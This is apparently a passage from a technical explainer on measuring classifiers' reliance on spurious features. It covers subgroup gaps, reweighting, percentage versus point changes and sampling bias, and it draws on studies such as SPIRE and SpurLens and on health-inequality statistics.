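The classifier must also stay the same. If someone retrains it on data with different subgroup sizes, its accuracies may change and the old gaps may no longer apply. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple case with two subpopulations, one where a spurious cue always agrees with the label and one where it always disagrees. Let ρ be the fraction of the training data in which the cue agrees, and suppose that training finds the classifier with the lowest average loss. They prove that as ρ rises from one half towards 1, the loss where the cue misleads minus the loss where it helps can't decrease,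 because mistakes on the misleading examples count for less in the average that training minimises.

They found a similar pattern in a simulation with TabPFN, a model already trained to make predictions from tables of data. The simulated data had four groups, which were equally large in the test set. As two groups came to dominate the training data, accuracy on the worst group fell much faster than mean accuracy across groups. When those two made up 90% of the training data, mean accuracy was about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

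So the same imbalance can both widen a gap and, when the test set shares it, keep the gap from showing in average accuracy.

Weighting each subgroup's accuracy by its size in the new data gives an estimate of a fixed classifier's accuracy there. For training, however, Asiaee and Aryan derive a compromise between the new proportions and those of the training data, because giving a few examples a lot of weight makes the trained model depend heavily on which examples happened to be collected. The compromise moves closer to the new proportions as the amount of data grows.

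### The balanced distribution

Plumb and colleagues' balanced distribution is one way to reweight the subgroups. It keeps the object's frequency m unchanged and sets both p and q to one half. For rackets, Both and Just Main then each make up 1.5% of the images, and Just Spurious and Neither each make up 48.5%. Recall falls to 64%, as in the earlier example, and overall error rises to about 1.3%.

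Nearly all of that rise comes from the photographs with rackets. People already appear in 53% of the COCO photographs without rackets, so setting q to one half changes little there. Only 4% of all images change subgroup, and error rates range from 0% on Neither to 58.8% on Just Main, so accuracy can fall by up to about 2.4 points under the bound from Kim and colleagues. It actually falls by 0.65 points.

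Plumb and colleagues keep m, the object's frequency, fixed because it strongly influences the classifier's relative accuracy on images with and without the object but does not lead the classifier to use the spurious feature. They set p and q equal to remove the original correlation without reversing it. Reversing it would directly penalise a classifier for relying on the feature.

Setting p and q to the same value, whatever it is, would make the object and the feature independent. The feature's natural frequency might seem the obvious choice, because it would leave the feature about as common as it was. People appear in 54% of COCO images, so using their natural frequency instead of one half would only change recall for rackets from 64% to 66%.

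The choice matters much more for rarer features. Plumb and colleagues give the example of forks and dining tables. Tables appear in 76% of the images with forks but only 10% of all images, so in the original data, fork images with a table outnumber those without one by about three to one. If p were set to 10%, the fork images without a table (Just Main) would outnumber the others by nine to one, and Just Main would go from being the less important subgroup to being much the more important one.

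Suppose a classifier found 80% of forks in images with tables and 40% in images without them. Its recall would be about 70% on the original data, 60% if half of the fork images had tables, and 44% if only 10% did. Plumb and colleagues consider the even split more conservative unless there is a specific reason to expect a change as drastic as the shift to 10%. An even split gives both subgroups equal importance, so it can never make the less important one the more important one.

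This argument is weaker for images without the object. The published frequencies imply that tables appear in about 8% of the images without forks. The natural frequency of 10% would be close to that, but the balanced distribution uses one half, which makes tables about six times as common. The change is even greater for sheep, a spurious feature for detecting dogs. They appear in only about 1% of the images without dogs, but in half of them on the balanced distribution.

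Plumb and colleagues ran into this difficulty when using SPIRE to create new training images. For a rare feature, reaching one half could have required over 100 times as many edited images as original ones in Just Spurious. When the object was rare, they therefore dropped the requirement for training data and aimed only to make the object equally likely with and without the feature. They kept the requirement for evaluation, where they could reweight accuracies measured on unedited photographs instead of creating edited ones.

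Researchers who construct their own test images can balance the subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues made their waterbird pictures by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test set, half of each kind appeared against each background, which gave the rare combinations enough pictures for a reliable accuracy estimate. To report average accuracy, they then weighted the subgroup accuracies by each subgroup's share of the training data.

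## Why are changes in a gap reported as percentages?

A change in a gap can look negligible in percentage points and still prevent a large share of a classifier's errors. Plumb and colleagues therefore report the relative change, which compares the change with the gap's original value:

Relative change = (new gap − original gap) / original gap

If the hallucination gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points, the relative change is −50%. The percentage is useful alongside the gap in points but can mislead on its own, especially when the original gap is small.

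### The case for percentages

Suppose retraining lowers the racket classifier's hallucination gap by 0.25 points, which halves it. If the improvement comes from fewer false positives in Just Spurious, it prevents about 12.8 errors per 10,000 COCO images, or 19% of all the classifier's errors. Lowering the recall gap of 45.4 points by the same 0.25 points would be a relative change of under 1%. If that improvement came from finding more rackets in Just Main, it would prevent less than one error per million images.

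The hallucination gap also could not have been larger, because there were so few false positives and all of them were photographs of people. A classifier that seldom reports absent objects always has a small hallucination gap in percentage points, even if all its mistakes are on photographs of people.

Percentages also help when combining results for many features. Plumb and colleagues averaged changes over the 29 pairs of objects they identified. An average in percentage points would mostly reflect the pairs with the largest gaps, whereas an average of percentages gives every pair the same weight.

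However, halving the racket classifier's gap halves its false positives in Just Spurious only because it has none in Neither. A classifier with a false positive rate of 10.5% on Just Spurious and 10% on Neither would also have a hallucination gap of 0.5 points, but halving that gap would prevent only about 2% of its false positives in Just Spurious.

Equal percentage reductions in a gap can also prevent different numbers of errors, because the percentage doesn't account for subgroup sizes. Halving the racket classifier's recall gap by raising accuracy on Just Main would prevent only 0.7 errors per 10,000 images.

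### Small original gaps make percentages unstable

Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with Feature Splitting, a method from Singh and colleagues. Feature Splitting assumes that half of the features a model learns are useful for detecting objects in their usual context, and the other half for detecting them elsewhere. On COCO, its mean and median effects pointed in opposite directions:

| Feature Splitting, 29 pairs | Mean relative change | Median relative change |
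|---|---|---|
| Average recall gap | +9.7% | −5.9% |
| Average hallucination gap | +25.7% | −6.9% |

The median of 29 values is the 15th in order of size, so the average hallucination gap shrank by at least 6.9% for 15 of the pairs. The mean change is still +25.7%, so the gaps for the other 14 pairs must have grown by at least 61% on average. The same calculation for the average recall gap gives growth of at least 26%.

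A few pairs with small original gaps could produce this pattern, as five invented hallucination gaps show:

| Pair | Original gap (points) | New gap (points) | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | −10% |
| B | 8.0 | 7.4 | −0.6 | −7.5% |
| C | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 | −6.7% |
| D | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 | −5% |
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +150% |

The mean relative change is +24%, but the median is −6.7%. Pair E alone makes the mean positive, although its gap grew by only 0.3 points and is still by far the smallest. The sum of the five gaps fell by 6.7%, from 28.2 to 26.3 points.

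Percentage changes are also lopsided, because a gap measured as an absolute value can shrink by at most 100% but can grow by any amount. If a method doubles one gap and halves another, the relative changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. This happens even when neither gap is small.

Small original gaps could explain the Feature Splitting results, but so could a real increase in reliance for some pairs with substantial gaps. The method lowered average precision on the balanced distribution from 46.2% to 44.7%, and Plumb and colleagues suggest that its assumption becomes less plausible as the number of spurious features grows. They published the changes for individual pairs only for SPIRE, whose mean and median were within one percentage point of each other, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

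Statisticians who study health inequality have the same difficulty with small denominators. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Kirkby, Antiporta and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 measures of inequality using surveys from 92 countries. In Afghanistan, the share of one-year-olds who had received no dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine ranged from 0.7% in one region to 82.4% in another. The ratio between those regions was over 100, largely because the lower figure was close to zero. If the lower figure had been zero, the ratio would have been undefined, just as the relative change in a gap is undefined when the original gap is zero.

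Percentage changes can also mislead when a gap is negative. If a recall gap goes from 2 points to −2 points, the formula gives −200%, although the gap is as large as before. If it goes from −1 point to −2 points, the formula gives +100%, although the signed gap has fallen. Taking absolute values first avoids both problems but discards the direction of the gap.

### Ratios and differences can rank results in opposite orders

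Whether to use points or percentages also matters when comparing two subgroups at one time. One can subtract one false positive rate from the other, as the hallucination gap does, or divide one by the other. Hosseini and colleagues measured false positive rates, which they call hallucination rates, for multimodal models on 100 ImageNet classes. Two of the models show how the choice can change the order:

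| | GPT-4o-mini | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate with the spurious feature | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| False positive rate without it | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Difference | about 5 points | 17.4 points |
| Ratio | 26 | 18.4 |

GPT-4o-mini has the larger ratio and LLaVA has the larger difference. Rounding makes GPT-4o-mini's ratio imprecise, since a reported rate of 0.2% could be anything between 0.15% and 0.25%. Even so, its ratio is at least 20.6 and LLaVA's is at most 19.4, so the order stays the same.

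The example illustrates only the arithmetic. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models directly, and they chose the most influential spurious feature separately for each model.

Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions over time when the rates in both groups rise or both fall, as Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities*. Suppose retraining lowers a classifier's false positive rate from 10% to 4% on Just Spurious and from 5% to 1% on Neither. The hallucination gap falls from 5 points to 3, a relative change of −40%, but the ratio of the two rates rises from 2 to 4.

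### The same debate in health statistics

Health researchers have argued for decades about whether to report absolute differences, in points, or relative ones. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (2007), Houweling, Kunst and colleagues compared rich and poor groups in 43 low- and middle-income countries and found that both kinds of measure vary with how common the outcome is. For example, if two equally large groups have an overall vaccination rate of 90%, their rates can differ by at most 20 points and their ratio can be at most 1.25, which happens when one group is at 100% and the other at 80%. A small inequality may therefore reflect the high overall rate rather than how fairly a country provides vaccines.

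A ratio can change much depending on whether it compares failures or successes. Poor women in Brazil were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely to have an attendant, because most births in both groups were attended.

The choice can even reverse a trend. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, discusses breast cancer screening among white and Hispanic women in the United States:

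| | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| White women screened | 52.7% | 68.0% |
| Hispanic women screened | 45.2% | 60.2% |
| Ratio of screening rates, white to Hispanic | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Ratio of non-screening rates, Hispanic to white | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.8 points |

The relative difference between groups shrank when measured by the share of women who were screened and grew when measured by the share who weren't, while the difference in percentage points barely changed. In 2005, statisticians at the US National Center for Health Statistics recommended always counting the adverse outcome, for consistency. Scanlan objects that this merely picks one flawed measure over another, because as an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between groups' rates tends to rise even if the underlying causes of inequality haven't changed. Houweling and colleagues accept this tendency but deny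 that it is nearly inevitable. Kazakhstan, for instance, had comparatively low child mortality and almost no relative difference between rich and poor.

In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed a rule for choosing which outcome to count, explained in *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022). For a beneficial treatment, her rule is to calculate the percentage decrease in bad outcomes. If a vaccine never causes polio, the percentage decrease in polio cases is the share of would-be cases that it prevents. The percentage increase in people without polio has no such meaning. For something harmful, such as smoking, her rule is to calculate the percentage decrease in survivors. If smoking never saves a life, this is the share of would-be survivors who die because of it.

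Retraining that corrects some errors and introduces no new ones is like the vaccine. Reducing false positives on Just Spurious from 0.5% to 0.25% corrects half of them, but increases the number of correct answers by only about 0.25%. A spurious feature that only causes false positives is like smoking. Under Sheps's rule, we would calculate the percentage decrease in correct answers when the feature is present, which is about 5% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for LLaVA. This ranks the two models in the same order as the difference in points, but we could attribute the decrease to the feature only if the images with and without it were otherwise alike.

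The relative change in a recall gap or hallucination gap is the same whether one counts correct answers or errors, because switching between them only reverses the sign of both the original gap and the new one. The choice does matter if one expresses the gap itself as a percentage of accuracy. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this, measuring reliance as the relative drop in a question-answering model's accuracy when a shortcut no longer works. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 86%, for instance, reduces the number of correct answers by 4.4% but increases the number of errors by 40%.

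Štefánik and colleagues also report that choosing a model by its accuracy on certain other datasets could increase reliance on shortcuts by 23%. Average reliance among their ten models ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%, so a 23% increase is about one percentage point.

A percentage reduction alone does not show how large the gap was originally. Kirkby and colleagues found that the relative difference between the shares of urban and rural children with no vaccine dose was similar in Egypt and Angola, but the absolute difference was 0.5 points in Egypt and 32.1 in Angola. Likewise, a 50% reduction in a recall gap could mean a fall from 40 points to 20 or from 0.4 points to 0.2.

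Readers often don't get the information they need to tell such cases apart. *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities* (King, Harper and Young, 2012) reviewed 344 articles on health inequality and found that 75% gave only relative measures, 18% only absolute measures and 7% both. Nearly half of the articles with only relative measures also left out the underlying rates, so readers couldn't work out the absolute difference.

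The omission can change the conclusion. King and colleagues give the example of a combination drug therapy for HIV that greatly reduced deaths in every group. Studies of relative differences found that inequality in mortality had widened, while studies of absolute differences found that it had narrowed. The choice of measure also affects readers' judgement. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* describes an experiment in which participants who saw only the death rates of two groups tended to judge the trend by the absolute difference. When the two measures conflicted, participants were more likely to change their estimate if they saw the relative measure than if they saw the absolute one.

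### What a full report should contain

In *Writing about health inequality*, Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) pass on the World Health Organization's advice to report each subgroup's figures and share of the population, along with the overall average; to include both absolute and relative measures when summarizing inequality; and to flag results from small samples. They also warn against confusing percentages with percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55%, for example, is an increase of 10%, or 5 percentage points.

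The same information would make a change in a classifier's gaps much easier to interpret. Here is how part of such a report might look for an imaginary retraining of the racket classifier:

| Subgroup | Images per 10,000 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 297 | 86.6% | 84.6% | 39.8 | 45.7 |
| Just Main | 3 | 41.2% | 45.2% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
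| Just Spurious | 5,103 | 99.5% | 99.75% | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Neither | 4,597 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The recall gap falls from 45.4 to 39.4 points, a relative change of −13%, and the hallucination gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points, a relative change of −50%. Errors rise by about six per 10,000 images in Both as the recall gap falls, and drop by about 13 per 10,000 images in Just Spurious as the hallucination gap falls.

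The report should also give the spread of the relative changes, both across training runs and across features. Plumb and colleagues trained each model eight times and published the standard deviation of the change in average precision, but not of the changes in the gaps. Retraining starts from the original model, so the original and retrained scores are not independent, and they calculated the standard deviation from the difference between the two. The same calculation would work for the gaps. For the spread across features, it would be best to list every original gap and its change, so readers could see whether a large average percentage came from a tiny original gap.

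## How are gaps estimated when subgroups are unlabelled or small?

When nobody has recorded which images contain the spurious feature, researchers can build the subgroups with an automatic score, such as an object detector's confidence that the feature is present. They then compare accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring images. Mistakes in the scores distort the estimated gaps, and small subgroups make the estimates noisy. With 30 images, an accuracy of 41% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Averaging over many measurements reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove errors that push every gap in the same direction.

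### Ranking images with an object detector

COCO marks people and 79 other kinds of object, so Plumb and colleagues could sort its images into subgroups directly. It has no label for tennis courts, which are another likely cue for rackets. SpurLens, the pipeline that Hosseini and colleagues built for multimodal models, can test cues like this without human labels. For images that contain the target object, it works as follows:

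1. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of the target. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable candidates, such as parts of the target (the screen of a laptop) and things that a detector can't locate (sunlight).
2. OWLv2, a detector that can look for any object named in words, searches every image for each remaining candidate. The image's score is the detector's highest confidence, from 0 to 1, that the candidate appears somewhere in it.
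3. For each candidate, SpurLens sorts the images by score and keeps the K highest and the K lowest. K is 100 for COCO and 50 for ImageNet.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded questions about whether the target is in each of these images.
5. The gap is the share of yes answers for the top K images minus the share for the bottom K. SpurLens reports the candidate with the largest gap.

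This gap is a version of the recall gap. Applying the same steps to images without the target gives a version of the hallucination gap.

The average recognition gap over 79 kinds of COCO object ranged from 10.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 20.4 points for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3.5 recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without it, and GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% and 67.6%. The gaps varied greatly between objects. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 1.3 points for giraffes in savannah and 67.2 points for computer keyboards with a wrist rest. For tennis rackets, a court was the strongest cue for all five models tested, with gaps from 12.0 to 19.3 points.

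Moayeri and colleagues' earlier ranking method needed more human work. People looked at the images that most strongly activated individual units of a neural network and judged whether each unit responded to the object or to a spurious feature. They found spurious features for only 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

SpurLens compares only the two ends of a ranking. A photograph with a small or half-hidden court may fall in the middle, where it affects neither average. The result can therefore differ from the recall gap over all the images, so it can't simply replace that gap in the reweighting formula. Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps shrank as K grew and levelled off at about K = 60. They attribute the shrinkage to the less extreme images that a larger K brings in. Some of the shrinkage may come from choosing the largest gap, since chance differences between candidates are bigger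 when K is small.

To check the detector, they asked people whether the cue was present in the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes. People agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet images. They also recalculated the gaps for 20 COCO object-cue pairs using human labels for the cue, and these gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the detector-based gaps. The high correlation shows that the detector puts the gaps in nearly the right order, but it would be just as high if the detector made every gap 15% too small.

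### Splitting questions by a heuristic score

A similar approach works for text, where a simple program can often calculate how strongly a shortcut is present. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. One suspected shortcut is to choose an answer close to words from the question, so the paper scored each example by the number of words between the correct answer and the nearest question word. Other scores included the length of the answer and the number of words shared by the question and the passage.

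For each shortcut, the method has five steps:

1. Calculate the score for every question in the test set.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions into those above it and the rest.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from one side and measure the model's accuracy on them. Do this 100 times for each side.
4. For each side, find the interval that contains the middle 95% of the 100 accuracies.
5. Report the distance between the two intervals, or zero if they overlap.

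Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions correctly in one subgroup and 75% in the other. With 800 questions in each subgroup, the confidence intervals run from about 82.5% to 87.5% and from about 72% to 78%. The reported gap is the distance between the two intervals, about 4.5 points, although the accuracies differ by 10 points.

Mikula and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a lower bound, and calculate a probability of about 95% that the true difference is at least that large. For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound is more reliable than that, because it fails only if chance errors on the two sides together exceed the sum of both margins. In this example, that would happen about 0.3% of the time.

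However, the figure depends on the sample size as well as the gap. With samples of 3,200 questions, the intervals would be half as wide and the same two accuracies would give a distance of about 7.3 points. Figures from tests with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. Mikula and colleagues advise against ranking two shortcuts whose figures are close, even when the sample sizes are equal.

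The chosen threshold gives the largest difference in performance between the questions on either side of it. For the word-distance score, the best threshold for the language model BERT was seven words, which left 1,651 of the 10,570 test questions on the side where it did worse. The search may have missed thresholds that give a larger difference, which is another reason the result is described as a lower bound. However, trying many thresholds on the same questions also favours those where the difference is larger by chance.

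### How many images a gap needs

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For an accuracy a measured on n images, it is:

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The two subgroups being compared contain different images, so their chance errors are independent and the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

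Plumb and colleagues required at least 30 images in every subgroup, and where COCO had too few they added pictures from Google Images. At the rate of three per 10,000, finding 30 photographs with a racket and no people would require searching about 100,000 COCO photographs. Adding web pictures is much easier, but they may differ from COCO photographs in other ways, such as showing the racket large and centred on a plain background. The recall gap would then partly measure the difference between the two sources.

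With 30 images, an accuracy of 41.2% has a standard error of 9 points and a 95% interval from about 24% to 59%. If accuracy on Both is 86.6% and comes from many more images, the recall gap is between about 28 and 63 points. So 30 images are enough to show that the racket classifier has a large recall gap, but not to measure it precisely. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images, and a margin of 5 points would take about 370.

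Thirty images are too few to measure a rare error rate accurately. If the true error rate on Just Spurious is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 30 images is 0.995³⁰, or 86%, so the hallucination gap would usually appear to be zero. A single error would give a measured rate of 3.3%, more than six times the true rate. If there are no errors in 30 images, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 10%.

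The number of images needed to measure a 0.5-point hallucination gap depends on the false positive rates behind it. If d is the desired margin and the false positive rates in the two subgroups are F₁ and F₂, the number per subgroup is:

n = 1.96² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / d²

The table applies this to two classifiers that both have a gap of 0.5 points. The first has the racket classifier's rates.

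| False positive rates on Just Spurious and Neither | Images per subgroup for a margin of 0.5 points | For an 80% chance of detecting the gap | For a margin of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0% | 765 | about 1,600 | 19,100 |
| 10.5% and 10% | 28,300 | about 57,800 | 707,000 |

A sample that gives a margin of 0.5 points has only about a 50% chance of distinguishing the gap from zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many images. Telling whether retraining has halved the gap would require an even smaller margin.

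Large samples are available for rackets because the Just Spurious and Neither subgroups each make up about half of COCO. They are harder to get when the spurious feature is rare. Sheep appear in about 1% of the COCO images without dogs, so finding 1,600 images with sheep but no dogs would take about 160,000 dog-free photographs.

### Borrowing information from other subgroups

When more images aren't available, a statistical model can make better use of the existing ones. Such a model usually combines a subgroup's measured accuracy with a prediction based on other subgroups, giving the prediction more weight when the subgroup is small.

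Suppose that accuracy on Just Main averages 60% across many other kinds of object, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The racket classifier's accuracy of 41% has a standard error of 9 points. Its own accuracy would get a weight of 10² / (10² + 9²), or 55%, and the average for other objects would get the remaining 45%, so the combined estimate would be about 50%. The standard error would fall from 9 points to 6.7, provided that rackets are similar enough to the other objects. If rackets were unusually hard to detect without people, the estimate would be too high.

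*Model-based metrics* (2021) reports that, for small subgroups, this kind of method often gives more accurate estimates and much narrower intervals than using each subgroup's data alone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) improved on this, with reliable estimates even for some subgroups of fewer than 25 people. The right amount of smoothing is hard to know in advance. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for choosing between smoothing models and finds that smoothing improved both the estimates and their intervals.

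But *Model-based metrics* also warns that sharing data across subgroups makes their estimates depend on one another, which complicates estimates of the differences between them. A model that pulled the accuracies on Both and Just Main towards a common average would shrink the recall gap it was supposed to measure. It would be safer to combine Just Main for rackets with Just Main for other objects, and Both for rackets with Both for other objects.

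### Choosing the largest of many gaps

SpurLens tests many candidate cues and reports the one with the largest gap. This makes the reported gap too large on average, because a cue is more likely to be chosen if its measured gap is larger than its true gap by chance.

Suppose a model recognises 88% of the objects whatever else is in the image, so every true gap is zero. If each gap compares 100 images at each end of a ranking, its standard error is about 4.6 points. With 16 irrelevant cues and independent errors, the largest estimated gap would average about 1.77 standard errors above zero, or about 8 points.

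Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect by ranking images at random. For each kind of object they made 16 random rankings and took the largest gap, repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. They did this for four of the five models:

| Model | Largest SpurLens gap on COCO | Largest gap from random rankings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 points | 8.7 points | 6.5 points |
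| Llama 3.2 | 14.8 points | 8.6 points | 6.2 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0 points | 8.4 points | 7.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 points | 10.6 points | 9.8 points |

Random rankings produced gaps more than half as large as the ones SpurLens reported. Choosing the largest gap exaggerates the result for each kind of object, so averaging over 79 kinds doesn't reduce the bias.

But subtracting the random figure probably corrects too much. If one cue has a far larger true gap than the rest, it will rank first despite chance errors, so choosing it adds almost no bias. The bias approaches the random figure only when the leading candidates have similar true gaps. The average true gap of the chosen cues therefore probably lies between the excess and the full SpurLens gap, assuming SpurLens compared about as many distinct cues as there were random rankings.

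The excess was sometimes small. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes chosen for their strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL had an average gap of 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 for random rankings. Hosseini and colleagues published no gap for random rankings for Qwen3.5. The arithmetic above gives about 7 points for a model with the same accuracy on COCO, so selection could account for much of Qwen3.5's 10.5-point gap.

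A better remedy is to choose the cue on one half of the images and measure its gap on the other half, where the chance errors that helped the cue rank first don't recur. Each step then uses half as many images, so the gap is noisier, but it is no longer too large on average. The 29 pairs in the SPIRE study are less affected by this overestimation because Plumb and colleagues chose them by how often removing an object changed the prediction, not by the size of their gaps.

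Comparing more subgroups also inflates the estimated gap. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents treat people from different groups differently, measures the gap as the highest group score minus the lowest. With six groups and no real differences, chance alone makes this range about 2.25 times as large on average as the absolute difference between two scores. Of 40 results, 32 exceeded the noise expected between two scores, but that threshold is too low for a six-group range. Worst-group accuracy is also biased, because the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to be too low.

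### Taking absolute values of noisy gaps

A measured signed gap is correct on average because chance errors in opposite directions cancel, but its absolute value tends to be too large. If the true recall gap is zero and the measured gap is −6 points in one sample and +6 in another, the average signed gap is zero but the average absolute gap is 6 points.

If the true gap is zero and errors are roughly normal, the estimated absolute gap will average about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times the standard error. With a standard error of 9 points, as for 30 images in Just Main, a classifier with no true recall gap would have an estimated absolute gap of about 7 points on average. This upward bias almost disappears once the true gap is more than two standard errors from zero, so it hardly affects the racket classifier's gap of 45.4 points.

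This upward bias from sampling noise matters more when judging improvements. Suppose retraining reduces a true recall gap from 10 points to zero, and the standard error is 9 points both times. The measured absolute gap would fall on average from about 11.2 points to 7.2, a reduction of 36% instead of the true 100%. The average recall gap and average hallucination gap have the same weakness because they take the absolute value at every threshold.

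The bias can also make an increase in the gap look smaller than it is. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) gives an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, where an update increases the true gap by 5 points. The estimated absolute gap is too large by 1.99 points on average before the update and by 0.04 points after it, so the increase appears to be only about 3 points. Averaging ten such audits cuts the standard deviation to 31.6% of its original value but leaves the bias unchanged, so the interval narrows around a biased estimate.

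Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects many common measures of disparity. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, and all six measures they tried were too large on average. The bias was worse when they divided the same people into more groups, because each group was smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age groups when the real differences are the same size.

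For one measure, the variance of accuracy between groups, the size of the bias is known. It equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so one can estimate that average and subtract it. With two subgroups, the variance is half the squared gap, and the correction becomes:

Corrected squared gap = (measured gap)² − SE₁² − SE₂²

If the measured recall gap is 10 points and the standard errors are 9 points and nearly zero, the corrected squared gap is 100 − 81 = 19, or a gap of 4.4 points. With the same standard errors, a measured gap of 45.4 points is corrected to 44.5. The corrected squared gap can be negative when the measured gap is small. Lum and colleagues then set it to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

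Resampling the data to obtain an interval requires a second correction, because the accuracies in the original sample already contain chance errors and resampling adds more. In a simulation with 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people, 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, with or without the first correction. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, the intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. The method in *Think Twice* largely avoids this problem because it resamples each side's accuracy, which has no such bias, and calculates the distance only at the end.

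The corrections changed the conclusion when Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in a 1994 US census earned over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. With both corrections, the intervals included zero, so the data were consistent with equal rates but didn't rule out a difference.

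For a single pair of subgroups, the simplest remedy is to report the gap with its sign. If an average over many pairs has to ignore direction, corrected squared gaps are more reliable than plain absolute values.

### Mislabelled subgroups

Errors in deciding which images contain the spurious feature usually make gaps smaller, because they mix the two subgroups together. Let α be the fraction of the images labelled Both that actually belong in Just Main, and let β be the fraction of those labelled Just Main that actually belong in Both. If the classifier is equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled images from the same true subgroup, the measured accuracies are:

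Measured Acc(Both) = (1 − α) Acc(Both) + α Acc(Just Main)

Measured Acc(Just Main) = (1 − β) Acc(Just Main) + β Acc(Both)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Measured recall gap = (1 − α − β) × true recall gap

The same derivation works for the hallucination gap. In the human check of SpurLens on COCO, people agreed with the detector on 89% of the top images and 96% of the bottom ones. α is therefore 0.11 and β is 0.04, so the measured gap would be 85% of the true one. On ImageNet, where agreement was 84% and 94.8%, the measured gap would be about 79% of the true one.

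These figures may be optimistic, because people checked only the ten images at each end, while the gaps used 50 or 100. The lower part of the top group probably contains more mistakes. If only 60 images of an object contain the cue, at least 40 of the top 100 must lack it, and the measured gap can be at most 60% of the true one. The choice of detector also matters. Hosseini and colleagues tried two alternatives to OWLv2. Grounding DINO often reported cues that weren't there, and YOLO-World often missed cues.

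Even an accurate labeller can put many wrong images in a rare subgroup. Suppose a program labels COCO images for people and misses the people in 1% of the photographs that contain them. Per 10,000 images, it would wrongly move about three racket photographs from Both to Just Main, which should contain only three. Half of the images labelled Just Main would then contain people, and the measured recall gap would fall from 45.4 points to about 23. Checking those few images by hand would fix most of the error with little effort.

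If α and β are known, dividing the measured gap by 1 − α − β corrects the shrinkage, but it enlarges chance errors by the same factor. The correction assumes that labelling mistakes are independent of the classifier's mistakes, which may be false. For example, a dark photograph could make the detector miss a person and the classifier miss the racket. The photographs wrongly moved to Just Main would then be unusually hard, and the recall gap would shrink less than the formula predicts, or even grow.

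*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies the bias in estimated gaps when an auditor has only an estimated probability that each person belongs to a group. The bias depends on how strongly the outcome is related to true group membership among people with the same estimated probability. Measuring this relationship requires some true labels, so the paper derives a limit on the bias from a range of plausible values for its strength. In its simulations, fairly modest ranges were enough for the limit to hold, even in rather extreme cases.

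### Objects that nobody annotated

Missing annotations for the target object can make a hallucination gap appear where none exists. If a photograph contains a keyboard that the annotators didn't mark, a model's correct "yes" counts as a false positive. Unmarked keyboards are probably more common next to a monitor than elsewhere, so these apparent errors occur mostly in Just Spurious.

For example, suppose that 5% of the images in Just Spurious contain an unmarked target, that no images in Neither do, and that the model recognises 90% of the unmarked targets. Even if the model never reported an object that wasn't there, its hallucination gap would appear to be 4.5 points. Hosseini and colleagues left keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of their hallucination results on COCO because annotators had often missed them. They kept all three in the recognition results, which were based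 only on images where annotators had marked the object.

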